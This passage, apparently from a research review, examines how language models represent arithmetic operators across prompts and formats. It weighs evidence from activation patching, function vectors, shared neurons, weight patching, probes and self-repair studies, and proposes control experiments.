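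A transferred vector can also bring the wrong answer format. In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) gave Llama 3.1 70B a prompt that mixed examples of antonyms with examples of translation into French. For "salty", the model preferred the French word and gave "sweet" a probability of 2%. An antonym vector taken from ordinary English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. A vector taken from multiple-choice questions about antonyms instead raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because the model had learned to begin those answers with a bracket. Such a mismatch could hide a successful transfer, but it can't explain Quirke's failures, because Quirke's prompts shared their answer format.

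Quirke also looked for an operator that could override a cue in a model small enough to control completely. Three copies of a two-layer transformer, trained from different random starting points, learned to add or subtract single digits and keep only the last digit of the result, and all three were always correct. In one copy, swapping the state at the operator's token between an addition and a subtraction prompt transferred the operation 97% of the time. Adding the average difference between the two kinds of state raised the transfer rate from 4% to 94%, while the best control vector of the same size reached 33%.

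The other two copies had no strong carrier of the operator at that position, so they couldn't be used to check the method. All three copies had the same design and training and solved the task equally well, but only one stored the operator where a simple patch could move it.

### Heads that carry "+1"

The best evidence that particular heads can carry an arithmetic operation comes from a task with deliberately wrong sums. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization*, Ye, Jia and Ren (2025) gave models examples such as "1 + 1 = 3" and "2 + 2 = 5", followed by "3 + 3 =". The ordinary answer is 6, but a model that has learned the pattern should answer 7. All six models they tested could do this to some extent, and accuracy rose with the number of examples.

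They traced the behaviour in Gemma-2 9B, which has 42 layers with 16 heads each, by path patching. This method replaces a head's output but lets the change reach only one chosen destination, such as the output logits or another head, so it can show which components directly affect others. The replacements came from a run with correct examples. The score is the sign-reversed normalized effect, computed from $F$, the logit of 6 minus the logit of 7. It is 0 if nothing changes and −100% if the model returns completely to ordinary addition.

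Ten heads had direct effects larger than 2% on the output. Four were in the last two layers and seemed to compare the two candidate answers. The other six, in layers 25 to 39, attended from the final "=" to the answers in the earlier examples, and the strongest of these had an effect of −27%. Eight more heads supplied these six with information. They attended from each example's answer to the "=" just before it, where the model would have been predicting the correct sum. Ye and colleagues suggest that these eight heads detect the difference between the predicted and actual answers.

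With 16 examples in the prompt, Gemma gave the off-by-one answer 86% of the time. Replacing the outputs of the six heads with their outputs from correct sums made it give the ordinary sum every time, while replacing those of six random heads had little effect. This shows that the six heads are necessary for the off-by-one answer. But setting their outputs to zero had the same result, so the patch removed the "+1" rather than transferring ordinary addition.

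In the transfer test, Ye and colleagues took the outputs of the six heads and three weaker ones from off-by-one prompts and added them to a prompt without any sums, such as "2 = 2" followed by "3 =". The model would normally continue with 3, but the added outputs together raised the logit of 4. Each head contributed a different part of the effect. One raised the logit of the number one above the input, another raised the logits of all larger digits, and a third lowered the logit of the input itself.

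As a close equivalent of a matched control, they also used outputs of the same heads from correct sums in the same format, and these favoured 3 instead of 4. When the examples were off by a different amount, such as two too many or one too few, the effects of several heads changed accordingly. Quirke's time head failed this kind of comparison, since a source with the same operation had at least as much effect as one with the opposite operation.

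The test still does not demonstrate an operator override. The single example "2 = 2" is only a weak cue to copy the number, and the published results report changes in logits, not how often the model answered 4. "+1" also combines an operator with an operand, so changing "+1" to "+2" changes only the number. The same applies to *Understanding In-context Learning of Addition via Activation Subspaces* (Hu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), which traced Llama-3 8B's ability to learn "add $k$" from examples to three heads.

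The off-by-one heads probably act on a sum the model has already computed. In Gemma, logit-lens curves for correct and off-by-one examples began to separate clearly only after layer 25. In Llama-3 8B, the corresponding heads were in layers 23 and 26, about ten layers after the operator reached the last position in word problems. In Llama-2 7B, they were in layers 29 to 31, and none were among the ten strongest function-vector heads, which were in layers 9 to 16. So the heads that adjust a result may belong to a different mechanism from the heads that signal whether to add or subtract.

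Nor did the identified heads account for the whole behaviour. $F$ was 7.17 with correct examples and −1.26 with off-by-one examples. When Ye and colleagues disabled the "+1" signal in every other head, $F$ was 0.56, which recovers

$$\frac{7.17 - 0.56}{7.17 - (-1.26)} = 78.4\%$$

of the difference. But because 0.56 is positive, the model on average still ranked 6 slightly above 7. Adding six more heads to the set raised the recovery to 89%. A set of heads can therefore carry most of an operation without carrying enough to change the answer.

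### What could reconcile the two results?

Cheng and colleagues replaced the whole state at the last position, and Quirke's main tests replaced the output of one to five heads. In symbols, with $h$ for the state, $a$ for a head's output, $S$ for the source and $R$ for the receiving prompt, the two patches are

$$h_R \rightarrow h_S \qquad\text{and}\qquad h_R \rightarrow h_R + (a_S - a_R)$$

The second leaves everything else in the receiving state unchanged. If ten heads each contribute a little to "subtract", replacing one of them leaves the other nine in place. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025) reports that in GPT-J, it took 20 heads patched together to restore more than 80% of the effect of patching all 448.

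Redundancy explains why answers don't change, but patching one of ten equal heads should still move the log-probability slightly in the right direction. Most of Quirke's patches in Llama and Mistral barely moved it or moved it in the wrong direction. So either the later layers respond only when a majority of the signals match, or the patched heads didn't carry the operator.

The second possibility is quite likely, at least in Llama. The three Llama heads in the table are in layers 0, 6 and 8, but in word problems the operator reached the last position only at layers 13 and 14. A test of a few selected heads can miss those layers, which a sweep over all layers would include. Quirke also patched these heads across the question, while Cheng and colleagues patched only its final token.

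The choice of score does not explain the disagreement. Quirke requires the answers to change order, which is stricter than requiring a rise in log-probability. But the time head had already failed on log-probability once the control was included, and most of the other heads had barely changed it.

The form of the receiving prompt may matter more. Quirke's questions name the operation with words such as "before" or "smallest", which later heads can attend to at any layer. A story only implies its operator, and the model may need a dozen layers to infer it. Both kinds of prompt specify an operation that the patch has to override. But replacing the whole state at the last position also deletes any information that position had gathered about the receiving prompt's operator. If later layers don't gather it again, the patch supplies a missing operator instead of overriding an existing one. This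 would explain why whole states succeeded in the word problems and in Hendel and colleagues' conflicting tasks while single heads failed.

The positive result is also in some doubt, because Cheng and colleagues didn't use a same-operator source as a control for their composed-answer curves. They copied states between same-operator problems to find the layers that handle the numbers. In Qwen's time head, a rise of more than a nat disappeared once a same-operator control was subtracted. But that rise was in the source answer, and any trace of the source's numbers could produce it. A rise in the composed answer is harder to produce by accident, because it also depends on the receiving prompt's numbers. The whole-state result therefore seems more likely than not to hold under a same-operator control, though perhaps at a reduced size.

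### An experiment that would decide

Both designs need to be run on the same model, and Llama-3 8B is the obvious choice. The receiving prompts would use the numbers 11 and 7 in three formats: a subtraction story, an explicit question such as "What is 11 minus 7?", and an expression with the operator missing, as in "11 ? 7 =". Each source prompt would ask for 5 + 3 in the same format as its receiving prompt, except that the expression with the missing operator would be paired with an explicit question. At the last position in layers 13 and 14, the researcher would copy the whole state, then the outputs of all heads together, then those of smaller sets of heads, and finally those of single heads. The score would be how often the model answers 18, the sum of 11 and 7.

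*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) uses controls that suit sets of heads. It patches several heads at once, then repeats the patch with a source that follows the same rule but contains different tokens, and again with the same number of random heads from outside the set. For arithmetic, the second source could be 9 + 6. If the patch carries addition, the model should answer 18 as often as it did with 5 + 3, even though the source answer has changed from 8 to 15. A source such as 10 − 2, which also has the answer 8 but uses subtraction, should leave the model's answer at 4.

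If many heads jointly carry the operator, patching the whole state or the full set of heads should produce 18, patching single heads should have little effect, and 18 should become more common as more heads are patched. If explicit cues are the main obstacle, patching the whole state should produce 18 for the story and the missing-operator prompt, but not when the question contains "minus". If 18 is just as common after a patch from 10 − 2, the original transfer depended on something other than the operator. If patching one or two heads at layers 13 and 14 is enough to produce 18, then heads can carry an operator between prompts after all, and searching for heads that matter to only one kind of task was the wrong way to find them.

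## Is an operator represented alike in symbols, words and code?

A cross-prompt patch can change the answer only if the later layers of the receiving run respond to the copied state as they would to a state computed in that run. Suppose a model represents addition with one vector in "5 + 3 =" and a different vector in "Mia has 5 apples and buys 3 more". A patch from the expression into a subtraction story might then fail, even though the copied state contained everything the model needs to add in an expression. A failed transfer between formats therefore doesn't show that the source state lacks information about the operator.

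A successful transfer between formats is stronger evidence of operator information than one within a format. If patching in a state from "5 + 3 =" makes the model answer 18 to a story about having 11 apples and losing 7, a shared plot or verb can't explain the result. Cheng and colleagues' transfer from stories with letters to stories with numbers is a weaker version of this test.

A model could also use separate states to select addition in symbols, stories and Python, but use the same neurons to calculate the sum. Most of the evidence on formats concerns the calculation, so it only indirectly shows how models represent the operator.

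### The neurons that calculate

*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* compared symbolic arithmetic, word problems and Python code in Llama-3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.2 1B. It examined neurons, the individual units inside MLP blocks, at the last position. It identified the important neurons for each format by combining activation patching with attribution patching, a fast method that estimates the effect of patching each neuron, for all neurons at once. It then kept only the neurons that were important in all three formats, which left between 733 and 803 per operator in Llama-3 8B.

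To repair failures, the experimenters copied the shared neurons' activations from stories or code that the model solved into symbolic versions that it got wrong. This corrected the following share of the wrong answers:

| Operator | From stories into symbols | From Python into symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Addition and subtraction | Over 97% | Over 97% |
| Multiplication | 80–85% | 80–85% |
| Division | About 90% | Less consistent, and lower when more neurons were copied |
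| Any operator, random neurons | Near 0% | Near 0% |

These rates are very high, and about 50 neurons per layer were enough for addition and subtraction. But the source and receiving prompts contained the same problem, so the patch could have corrected the model by supplying the answer.

The shared neurons likely carry the result of the calculation rather than only setting up the operation. They are in the late layers, and in Llama-3 8B a probe could read the answer more than half the time from layer 19 onwards in all three formats. The study also sorted the neurons by the kinds of crude rule that Nikankin and colleagues had described. For symbolic addition, about 79% of the labels it assigned concern the result and only about 21% the operands. Patching from a source with different operands can test whether the neurons carry the result. If the source is a story that calls for 5 + 3 and the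 failed prompt is "11 + 7 =", neurons that carry the result should push the model towards 8, while neurons that only set up an addition should let it reach 18.

The results are still good evidence that the formats share the machinery for calculating. When the experimenters kept 100 to 500 shared neurons in each late layer and replaced the others with their averages, the model added and subtracted at close to full performance in every format. The shared neurons also tended to follow similar rules across formats. In Llama-3 8B, 54% of the labeled shared addition neurons had exactly the same label in all three formats, compared with 5% by chance. The post *a geometric calculator*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes something similar in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, where the same neurons add days, months and other quantities.

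But the averaging experiment left the attention blocks and the earlier layers unchanged, including layers 13 and 14, where the operator arrives in word problems. The model could therefore still have selected the operator differently in each format.

### Circuits that respond to a change of sign

A circuit found by changing the operator is more relevant here. De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, wrote each of 2,000 problems in digits and in English, Spanish and Italian words. They paired every problem with a version that had the opposite signs, so that "44 + 22 =" went with "44 − 22 =". Then they estimated how much each MLP neuron at the last position contributed to the model's preference for one answer over the other. For neuron $i$, the estimate is

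$$\big(a_i(x) - a_i(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial M}{\partial a_i}$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are the two prompts, $a_i$ is the neuron's activation, and $M$ is the preference, with its slope measured on $x'$. A neuron scores highly if its activation differs between plus and minus and the output is sensitive to that difference.

De Varda and colleagues took the top 1% of neurons in each format and measured the overlap as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in either. If the overlap is $J$, the share of one set that also belongs to the other is $2J/(1+J)$. The table gives the averages for 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters:

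| Format | Median accuracy | Overlap with digits | Share of neurons in common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 87.4% | – | – |
| English words | 36.4% | 0.145 | About 25% |
| Spanish words | 17.9% | 0.078 | About 14% |
| Italian words | 6.8% | 0.069 | About 13% |

Two random sets of this size would share about 1% of their neurons. So the circuits overlap far more than they would by chance, but most of their neurons are different.

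The figures may understate how much of its circuitry a model shares between formats when it calculates correctly. De Varda and colleagues built the circuits from the models' answers whether or not they were correct, and most of the answers in words were wrong. In every combination of model and format with at least 30 correct answers, the digit circuit contributed more to the problems the model solved than to those it failed. Actually patching the digit circuit's neurons from one sign to the other confirmed the link in 35 of 38 combinations. Models hardly ever solved a problem in words without engaging the digit circuit, but they could engage it and still fail.

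These circuits don't isolate the operator either. As in other prompt pairs with the same numbers, changing the operator also changes the answer, so neurons that carry the answer score highly too.

*Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) examined circuits in five models, using connections between components instead of neurons. The circuits for the same sums in digits and in words were among the most similar of any pair of tasks, and they behaved similarly when applied to other tasks. A word-problem circuit fell between the circuits for calculating an expression and those for rewriting one. This is weak evidence about operators, because the word problems in each pair differed only in their numbers, and Llama-3.1 8B solved just 11% of them.

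The study also found that spelling out an expression uses a different circuit from calculating it, so two tasks don't necessarily share a circuit just because they share an input. But the study scored only the first word of the output. When a model spells out "2 * 1 + 3", that word is "two", which it can produce without using either operator. Kisako and colleagues caution that low overlap in such comparisons doesn't prove that the mechanisms are separate, because a few connections may account for much of the performance on several tasks.

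### Heads that cause an answer and heads that stay the same

Looking for a state that stays constant across formats can lead to the wrong components. Opiełka and colleagues tested this in two Llama and two Qwen models, using seven relations between words, such as antonyms and plurals, but no arithmetic tasks. The prompts gave examples of a relation as open questions in English or French, or as multiple-choice questions in English.

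One ranking of the attention heads used patching and put the heads that did most to restore the right answer at the top. Another compared each head's outputs on 1,050 prompts and favoured heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts shared a relation, whatever the format. In all four models, the two rankings had no top-five heads in common. Even the two top-100 lists for Llama 3.1 70B shared only six heads.

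The heads that caused the right answers gave very different outputs in different formats. Their combined output, the function vector, was nearly perpendicular for the same relation in open and multiple-choice questions. It would be natural to conclude that each format has its own mechanism, but patches between formats suggest otherwise. These patches kept identifying some of the same heads, and several of them worked. The table shows the largest average rise in the right answer's probability that any one head produced in Llama 3.1 70B:

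| Source format | Receiving format | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| French, open | English, open | 0.41 |
| Multiple choice | English, open | 0.23 |
| English, open | French, open | 0.22 |
| English, open | Multiple choice | 0.02 |

A vector from multiple-choice questions can restore the relation in an open question, even though it points in a largely different direction from the open format's usual vector. Later layers probably respond to more than one direction. The reverse patch, from open to multiple-choice questions, barely worked, perhaps because a multiple-choice answer also requires matching the right word to its letter. An experimenter who tried only the reverse patch would have wrongly concluded that the formats share nothing.

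The heads with constant outputs had some influence. In the prompt that mixed antonyms with French translations, adding their antonym vector raised the probability of "sweet" by 49 percentage points when the vector came from open English questions, 54 when it came from French questions and 35 when it came from multiple-choice questions. The function vector from multiple-choice questions had mostly raised the probability of an opening bracket. However, the constant vectors did almost nothing when the prompt contained no examples of the relation, so they seem to strengthen a relation already present rather than introduce one.

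For operators, this means a probe trained on expressions and tested on stories could succeed by finding the constant heads even if the model used other heads. It also means that comparing the directions of two operator states can't replace patching, because the states for "plus" and "buys 3 more" could be nearly perpendicular and still both make the model add.

### Notation in worked examples

A state that helps a model do arithmetic may carry the notation of the answer and no operator at all. Polyakov, Hepting and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability Analysis of Arithmetic In-Context Learning in Large Language Models*, studied prompts such as "1 + 3 + 4 = 8. 6 + 6 + 3 =", in which one worked example precedes the problem. They used only problems that the model solved with the example and failed without it, so accuracy with the intact example was 100% by construction. Then they altered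 the example. In Pythia-12B, the results were:

| Change to the example | Accuracy | Effect of patching the first MLP at the example's result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3.16 |
| Operands replaced by unrelated words or symbols | 69.4% | Not comparable |
| Wrong result, such as 15 | 37.4% | 2.53 |
| Right result in the wrong notation, such as "eight" | 30.6% | 1.53 |
| Wrong result in the wrong notation, such as "fifteen" | 29.2% | 1.38 |
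| Result replaced by an unrelated word or symbol | 0% | 0.71 |

The last column gives the change in the logit difference between the right answer and the model's original wrong answer. The paper concludes that a consistent pattern matters more than correct arithmetic. The patching effects support this, since changing the notation halved the effect while changing the number reduced it by a fifth. The accuracies are weaker evidence, because the gap between 37.4% and 30.6% is small. After seeing "eight", the model often wrote its answer in the wrong notation, and some of those answers may have been the right number.

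Function vectors provide the better evidence. Polyakov and colleagues averaged them over examples with different operations, so each vector was unlikely to specify a particular operation. Adding the vector for digits to prompts without an example still raised Pythia-12B's accuracy from 48.6% to 64.3%, as much as a real example did. In Llama-3.1 8B it raised accuracy from 30.0% to 55.0%, compared with 76.7% for a real example. A patched state can therefore make the right answer more likely just by making the model write a number in digits. This is a particular concern for patches between formats, which nearly always change the expected notation. A composed answer is safer to score, since a preference for digits would not make the model favour 18 over 4.

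### Moving a change of computation into another programming language

The most demanding test of a reusable state comes from code, where the same computation can be written in many languages. In *LLMs program using Reusable and Composable Abstract Representations*, Christensen, Ray and colleagues (2026) asked models to write short functions, such as one that adds up the digits of a number. Every prompt ended with the same instructions, and they edited the model's stored state at those final tokens. This state consists of the keys and values, the vectors that attention uses to carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

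Their idea is that the state is roughly a sum of separate parts:

$$Z(f,\lambda) \approx Z_0 + Z_F(f) + Z_L(\lambda)$$

Here $f$ is the computation, $\lambda$ is the programming language and $Z_0$ is common to all prompts. If this holds, subtracting the states for two computations in the same language cancels the language term, and the difference should work in any other language.

They tested this with modifiers, which are changes to a computation such as squaring or doubling its result. Suppose the receiving prompt asks for the sum of a number's digits in Rust, and the aim is to make the model write a function that squares that sum. The edit is

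$$\hat\Delta_M = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(f,\lambda,w)\in D}\big[Z(M[f],\lambda,w) - Z(f,\lambda,w)\big]$$

where $M[f]$ is the modified computation, $w$ is the wording, and $D$ is the set of source prompts. The design leaves out everything that the sources might have in common with the receiving prompt. No source in $D$ may use digit sums, Rust or the same wording. The edit might therefore come from squared products in Java and squared maximums in Haskell, and it can't contain a ready-made solution.

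A transfer counted only if the program passed its unit tests. Each model had 160 combinations to complete:

| Model | Successful transfers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| RWKV-7 13.3B | 111 | 69% |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 88 | 55% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 71 | 44% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 48 | 30% |

Random edits, edits for the wrong modifier and unedited runs never produced the target program. Some failures were partial successes. RWKV-7 is a recurrent network, which carries all its information about the prompt in one running state. Of its 49 failed programs, 48 contained the modifier, but in the wrong place or form.

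Averaging over several sources worked better than using a single one in all four models, which suggests that each source state also carries details of its own language or wording. In a related experiment, Christensen and colleagues copied an iterative strategy from Haskell into a Java prompt. The model wrote valid Java, but the program worked in a way more typical of Haskell than the one it wrote when asked directly for iteration in Java. Averaging did worse on an invented algorithm that adds one to every digit before summing. The averaged state made Gemma 4 31B write an ordinary digit sum in all ten languages, while states from single sources transferred the full algorithm in 42 of 50 cases.

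A modifier resembles an operator because it changes what the program does to its input. But the models were writing programs rather than calculating results. The edits also covered many layers and tokens at once, so they don't identify a specific layer.

The same study shows how a failed transfer can mislead. In Mistral Small 3.2, edits at the final tokens mostly failed. When the model could still attend to the original description, the edit was too weak to override it, and when the experimenters blocked that attention, the model wrote much worse code. Editing while the model wrote the program was another way to reach the information. The problem was clearer in a small trained transformer. It predicted its data as well as a second model with a narrower attention window, but combined edits succeeded in 9% of its trials, compared with 99% for the second model, because it kept little information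 at the edited position.

### Shared, partly shared or separate

The evidence best fits operator states that are partly shared across formats. If the states were fully separate, it would be hard to explain why modifiers transfer to languages and wordings that were not used to make the edit, or why multiple-choice vectors work in open questions. A single state for all formats is also unlikely, because some transfers work in only one direction, traces of Haskell appear in Java, and the circuits for digits and words overlap little. For arithmetic operators, this is still an inference from related cases, since none of these studies copied a last-position state from "5 + 3 =" into a subtraction story or a line of Python and checked for the composed answer.

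Layer curves could distinguish the three possibilities if a researcher ran the sweep both within a format and between formats. After correction for format effects, the composed answer should behave as follows:

| Operator states | Patch within a format | Patch between formats |
|---|---|---|
| One shared state | Peak in the middle layers | Peak of about the same height, in both directions |
| Partly shared states | Peak in the middle layers | Lower peak, possibly in one direction only |
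| Separate states | Peak in the middle layers | Flat |

The states for different formats may also start out separate and converge. The curve between formats would then rise a few layers later than the curves within each format. Christensen and colleagues found a similar pattern in code. In the middle layers, the computation explained more of the variation between states than the programming language did, but the language explained more in the layers before and after.

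A flat curve between formats could also come from patching at the wrong layer. If Python operands reached the last position at layer 12 and story operands at layer 15, a patch from Python at layer 13 would already contain the source's numbers, and the composed answer would never appear. To avoid this, an experimenter can first find the operator's window in each format, then copy from a layer inside the source's window to a layer inside the receiving prompt's window. As a check, patches near the top should produce the source answer even between formats with separate operator states. If they do, but the composed answer stays flat for every pairing of layers, separate states become the most likely explanation.

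## What can a peak at one layer not show?

Suppose the composed answer peaks when an experimenter patches the residual stream after layer 14, and all the controls give the expected results. The last position then holds operator information by layer 14, but layer 14 may not have computed it. The copied vector also includes whatever earlier layers wrote at that position and whatever attention brought in from other positions, where the model may already have computed the operator information.

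### Present by a layer, or produced there?

Two invented models illustrate the difference. In both, only layers 1 and 2 process the operator, and later layers retrieve the operands and calculate the answer.

In the relay model, attention in layer 1 brings the clue "buys" or "eats" to the last position. The MLP block in layer 2 then turns the clue into the signal that later layers read. In the shared model, attention in layer 1 and attention in layer 2 each write half of the signal (+1 for addition, −1 for subtraction), and later layers go by the sum. Patching from an addition story into a subtraction story has these results:

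| What the patch replaces | Relay model | Shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream after layer 1 | Adds | Undecided (1 − 1 = 0) |
| Residual stream after layer 2 | Adds | Adds (1 + 1 = 2) |
| Attention output of layer 1 | Adds | Undecided |
| Attention output of layer 2 | Still subtracts | Undecided |
| MLP output of layer 2 | Adds | Still subtracts |

A residual-stream sweep would place the operator at layer 1 in the relay model, before the signal exists in the form that later layers use. In the shared model it would place the operator at layer 2, although layer 1 wrote half of it. In the relay model, patching the blocks separately narrows the location to one attention block and one MLP block. In the shared model, patching either attention block alone produces only half the effect, and a score that counts composed answers might show nothing. Patching both together would reveal their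 combined effect, but a 32-layer model has 64 blocks and 2,016 possible pairs, so the experimenter needs some idea of which blocks to combine.

A successful MLP patch doesn't show that the MLP block produced the result alone either, because earlier layers had prepared its input in the source run. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the second layer responds to the combination. If you copy single activations from this run into a run on random words, the neuron's output restores "Prize", but the head's output doesn't, because "Peace" is still missing. If you copy from the random words into "Nobel Peace" instead, replacing either output breaks the answer. Patching in both directions can therefore reveal parts of a circuit that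 one direction misses.

In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, patching attention outputs began to have an effect around layer 13. This suggests that attention in these layers moves operator information to the last position. But the model may have computed the operator several layers earlier, at the verb or the question mark, and they didn't patch those positions.

### Swapping weights instead of activations

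Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, tried to find the components that create a signal, as opposed to those that pass it on. Their method needs two models with the same architecture, such as a base Llama model and its instruction-tuned version. Both receive the same prompt. The experimenter moves the weights of one attention head or one MLP neuron, $c$, from the tuned model into the base model and measures

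$$E_w(c) = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{F(M_{\text{base}}^{\,c \leftarrow \text{tuned}},x) - F(M_{\text{base}},x)}{F(M_{\text{tuned}},x) - F(M_{\text{base}},x)}\right]$$

where $F$ is the similarity between the model's state at a chosen layer and a direction that represents the instruction. The score is 1 if one component's weights close the whole gap between the models.

For an instruction to answer in capital letters, activation patching between the two models pointed mainly to attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching pointed to neurons in the early layers. Disabling a few of the heads badly damaged performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more. You would expect this if the heads route a signal they can't create.

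The method finds what tuning changed, which limits its use for arithmetic. A base model can already add and subtract, so its tuned version may have the same operator machinery. Snapshots from before and after a model learns to subtract would make a better pair. Sun and colleagues also stress that what they call a "source" depends on the pair of models and the size of the units they swap, so it may not be the ultimate origin of the signal. Testing every neuron is also slow, taking about 25 hours in a 3-billion-parameter model. A fast approximation took six seconds and found 80% of the same top neurons, but only 49% in a 13-billion-parameter model.

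### Why do a probe, the logit lens and a patch disagree?

Probing, the logit lens and patching can locate the same information at different layers even when all three work correctly. A probe succeeds once a classifier can read the information, and the logit lens succeeds once the model's output matrix can decode it. A patch succeeds only if later layers use the copied state and don't override it with information from the receiving prompt.

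In informal 2026 experiments on multiplication in Qwen2.5 7B, which has 28 layers, three methods gave different estimates of the layer where the answer appears. The problems were like 7 × 24 = 168, with one token per digit. A linear probe at layer 20 predicted the right answer digit 51% of the time and had it in its top three guesses 90% of the time. The probe was about as confident at layer 5. Copying in states from another problem at layer 20 rarely made the model produce that problem's answer, but the effect grew from layer 22 and was complete by layer 24. At that layer, the logit lens output had barely begun to change.

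Qwen had probably not done the multiplication by layer 5. More plausibly, attention had already brought in some information about the operands, and the probe could compute part of the product from it. For example, the last digit of 7 × 24 depends only on the 7 and the 4, and the rough size of the factors narrows down the first digit.

The lens probably lags because the answer is in a form that the remaining layers still have to translate. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measures this by training a small network to correct a middle-layer state before applying the output matrix, then comparing accuracy with and without the correction. A large gap means the information is present but not yet aligned with the output.

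Of the three estimates, layers 22 to 24 best indicate when Qwen can use the answer, because this estimate relies on the model's own later layers to read it. But all three estimates concern the digits of the answer and don't show when the model chooses multiplication as the operator. That choice could reach the last position earlier, as the operator did in Cheng and colleagues' stories.

Whether a probe or a patch succeeds at an earlier layer can depend on the position. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects and gather the information for their prediction at one summary position. A probe could decode the count there with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but patches there changed the prediction only in the final layers. At the positions of the objects, patches in the middle layers changed the prediction even though a probe could barely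 decode the count. In the final layers, a probe could decode it but patches had no effect, probably because the model had already moved the count to the summary position and no longer used the copy at the object positions.

Different interventions can also give different results. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026), a study of syntax in language models, found that pushing states along a probe's direction didn't change behaviour at any strength, but replacing the whole state did, with the effect concentrated at particular layers. If pushing along one direction has no effect, that is therefore weak evidence that a layer doesn't matter.

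### The same information in several places

*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* examines which layers have to process the name "Angela Merkel" for a model to complete "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is" with "German". To exclude a layer, the experimenters fed it activations for someone else, such as Bill Gates. They then searched for a set of layers that was enough to produce the right answer, but would no longer be enough if any layer were removed.

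In Llama 3.1 8B, the first such route ended at layer 4.6 on average. When the experimenters continued the search into later layers, they found a different route for 80.1% of the 2,000 facts, ending at about layer 14 on average. In Qwen3 8B, they found one for 82.7%.

If operators have backups like these, we could misread a layer curve in two ways. First, a patch at the last position might fail because later layers read the operator again from a second copy, perhaps at the question mark. The curve would then rise only at the layer where the model stops reading that copy. Second, a successful patch at layer 14 would show that the operator information there is enough to change the computation, but not that the information is only there.

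A backup route that appears only under intervention would not make the location of the normal route wrong. According to the study, it is unclear whether the model uses the second route in an ordinary run or whether it is left over from training. The second route's depth also depends on the experiment. When the experimenters excluded layers without inserting facts about another person, the average endpoint in Llama moved from about layer 14 to layer 18.

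A bigger problem for claims about a single layer is that, for 44.5% of the facts in Llama, the state at the end of the first route wasn't enough by itself. The model also needed versions of the name's state from earlier layers. This problem can't occur at the last position when the answer is a single token, because no later position reads from it. A residual-stream patch there is therefore safer than one at the operator's own token.

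### Pathways that are normally dormant

A patch can also work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a tiny network that copies its input $x$:

$$h = (x,\,0,\,x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2\cdot h_2 + 1\cdot h_3$$

In a normal run, only $h_3$ affects the output, because the output does not depend on $h_1$ and $h_2$ is always 0. Suppose the source input is 5 and the receiving input is 1, and the experimenter copies only the part of the state that lies along the direction halfway between $h_1$ and $h_2$. The hidden values change from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch turns a difference in $h_1$, which does not affect the output, into a change in $h_2$, which never varies in a normal run. It therefore only appears to show that this direction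 carries the input.

They report a similar case in GPT-2 small, on sentences that first mention Mary and John and then end with "John gave a bottle of milk to", where the right next word is "Mary". Their score is 0% if a patch changes nothing and 100% if it removes the model's average preference for "Mary". Patching the whole hidden state of the MLP block in layer 8 scored −8%, so it slightly helped the right answer. Patching only a single direction in that state, trained to change the answer, scored 46.7%. The score fell to 13.5% when they removed the part of this direction that can't affect the block's output.

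In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that this test is too strict because it also rejects $h_3$ in the toy network, where removing the disconnected part of that direction lowers the patched output from 5 to 1.8. They also regard the GPT-2 result as a failure to find anything, because the direction changed at most 4.2% of answers. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a consistent shift of about 50% matters even if no answers change, because three such components together would change them. Wu and colleagues' objection to the test is convincing, but it doesn't explain how patching part of a state can have a larger effect than patching the whole.

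Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, do explain it. They prove that if you split a state into perpendicular parts, the parts' effects approximately add up:

$$e(\text{part}) + e(\text{rest}) \approx e(\text{whole})$$

A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. For the GPT-2 figures, the rest would contribute about −8 − 46.7 = −54.7%. Training a direction to have the largest possible effect favours such parts. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect the network itself produces, changing nothing else, most of the excess disappeared. They recommend comparing any learned direction with a patch of the whole state, which requires no training.

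Cheng and colleagues patched whole states rather than a learned direction, so training could not have selected a misleading one. But the patch still puts a last position that is halfway through "x − y" alongside earlier positions that contain 5 and 3. This combination never occurs in an ordinary run, and the mismatch might itself activate a pathway. A same-operator source with letters creates a similar mismatch, which is another reason to include that control.

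### Later layers that push back

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, replaced the outputs of single attention heads with outputs from unrelated text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but replacing its output lowers that logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. Rushing and Nanda found this self-repair in many later layers of several models. The amount varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's direct contribution. Perhaps 30% of it came from the final rescaling step, because removing a head's output tends to shorten the vector and the rescaling then enlarges what is left.

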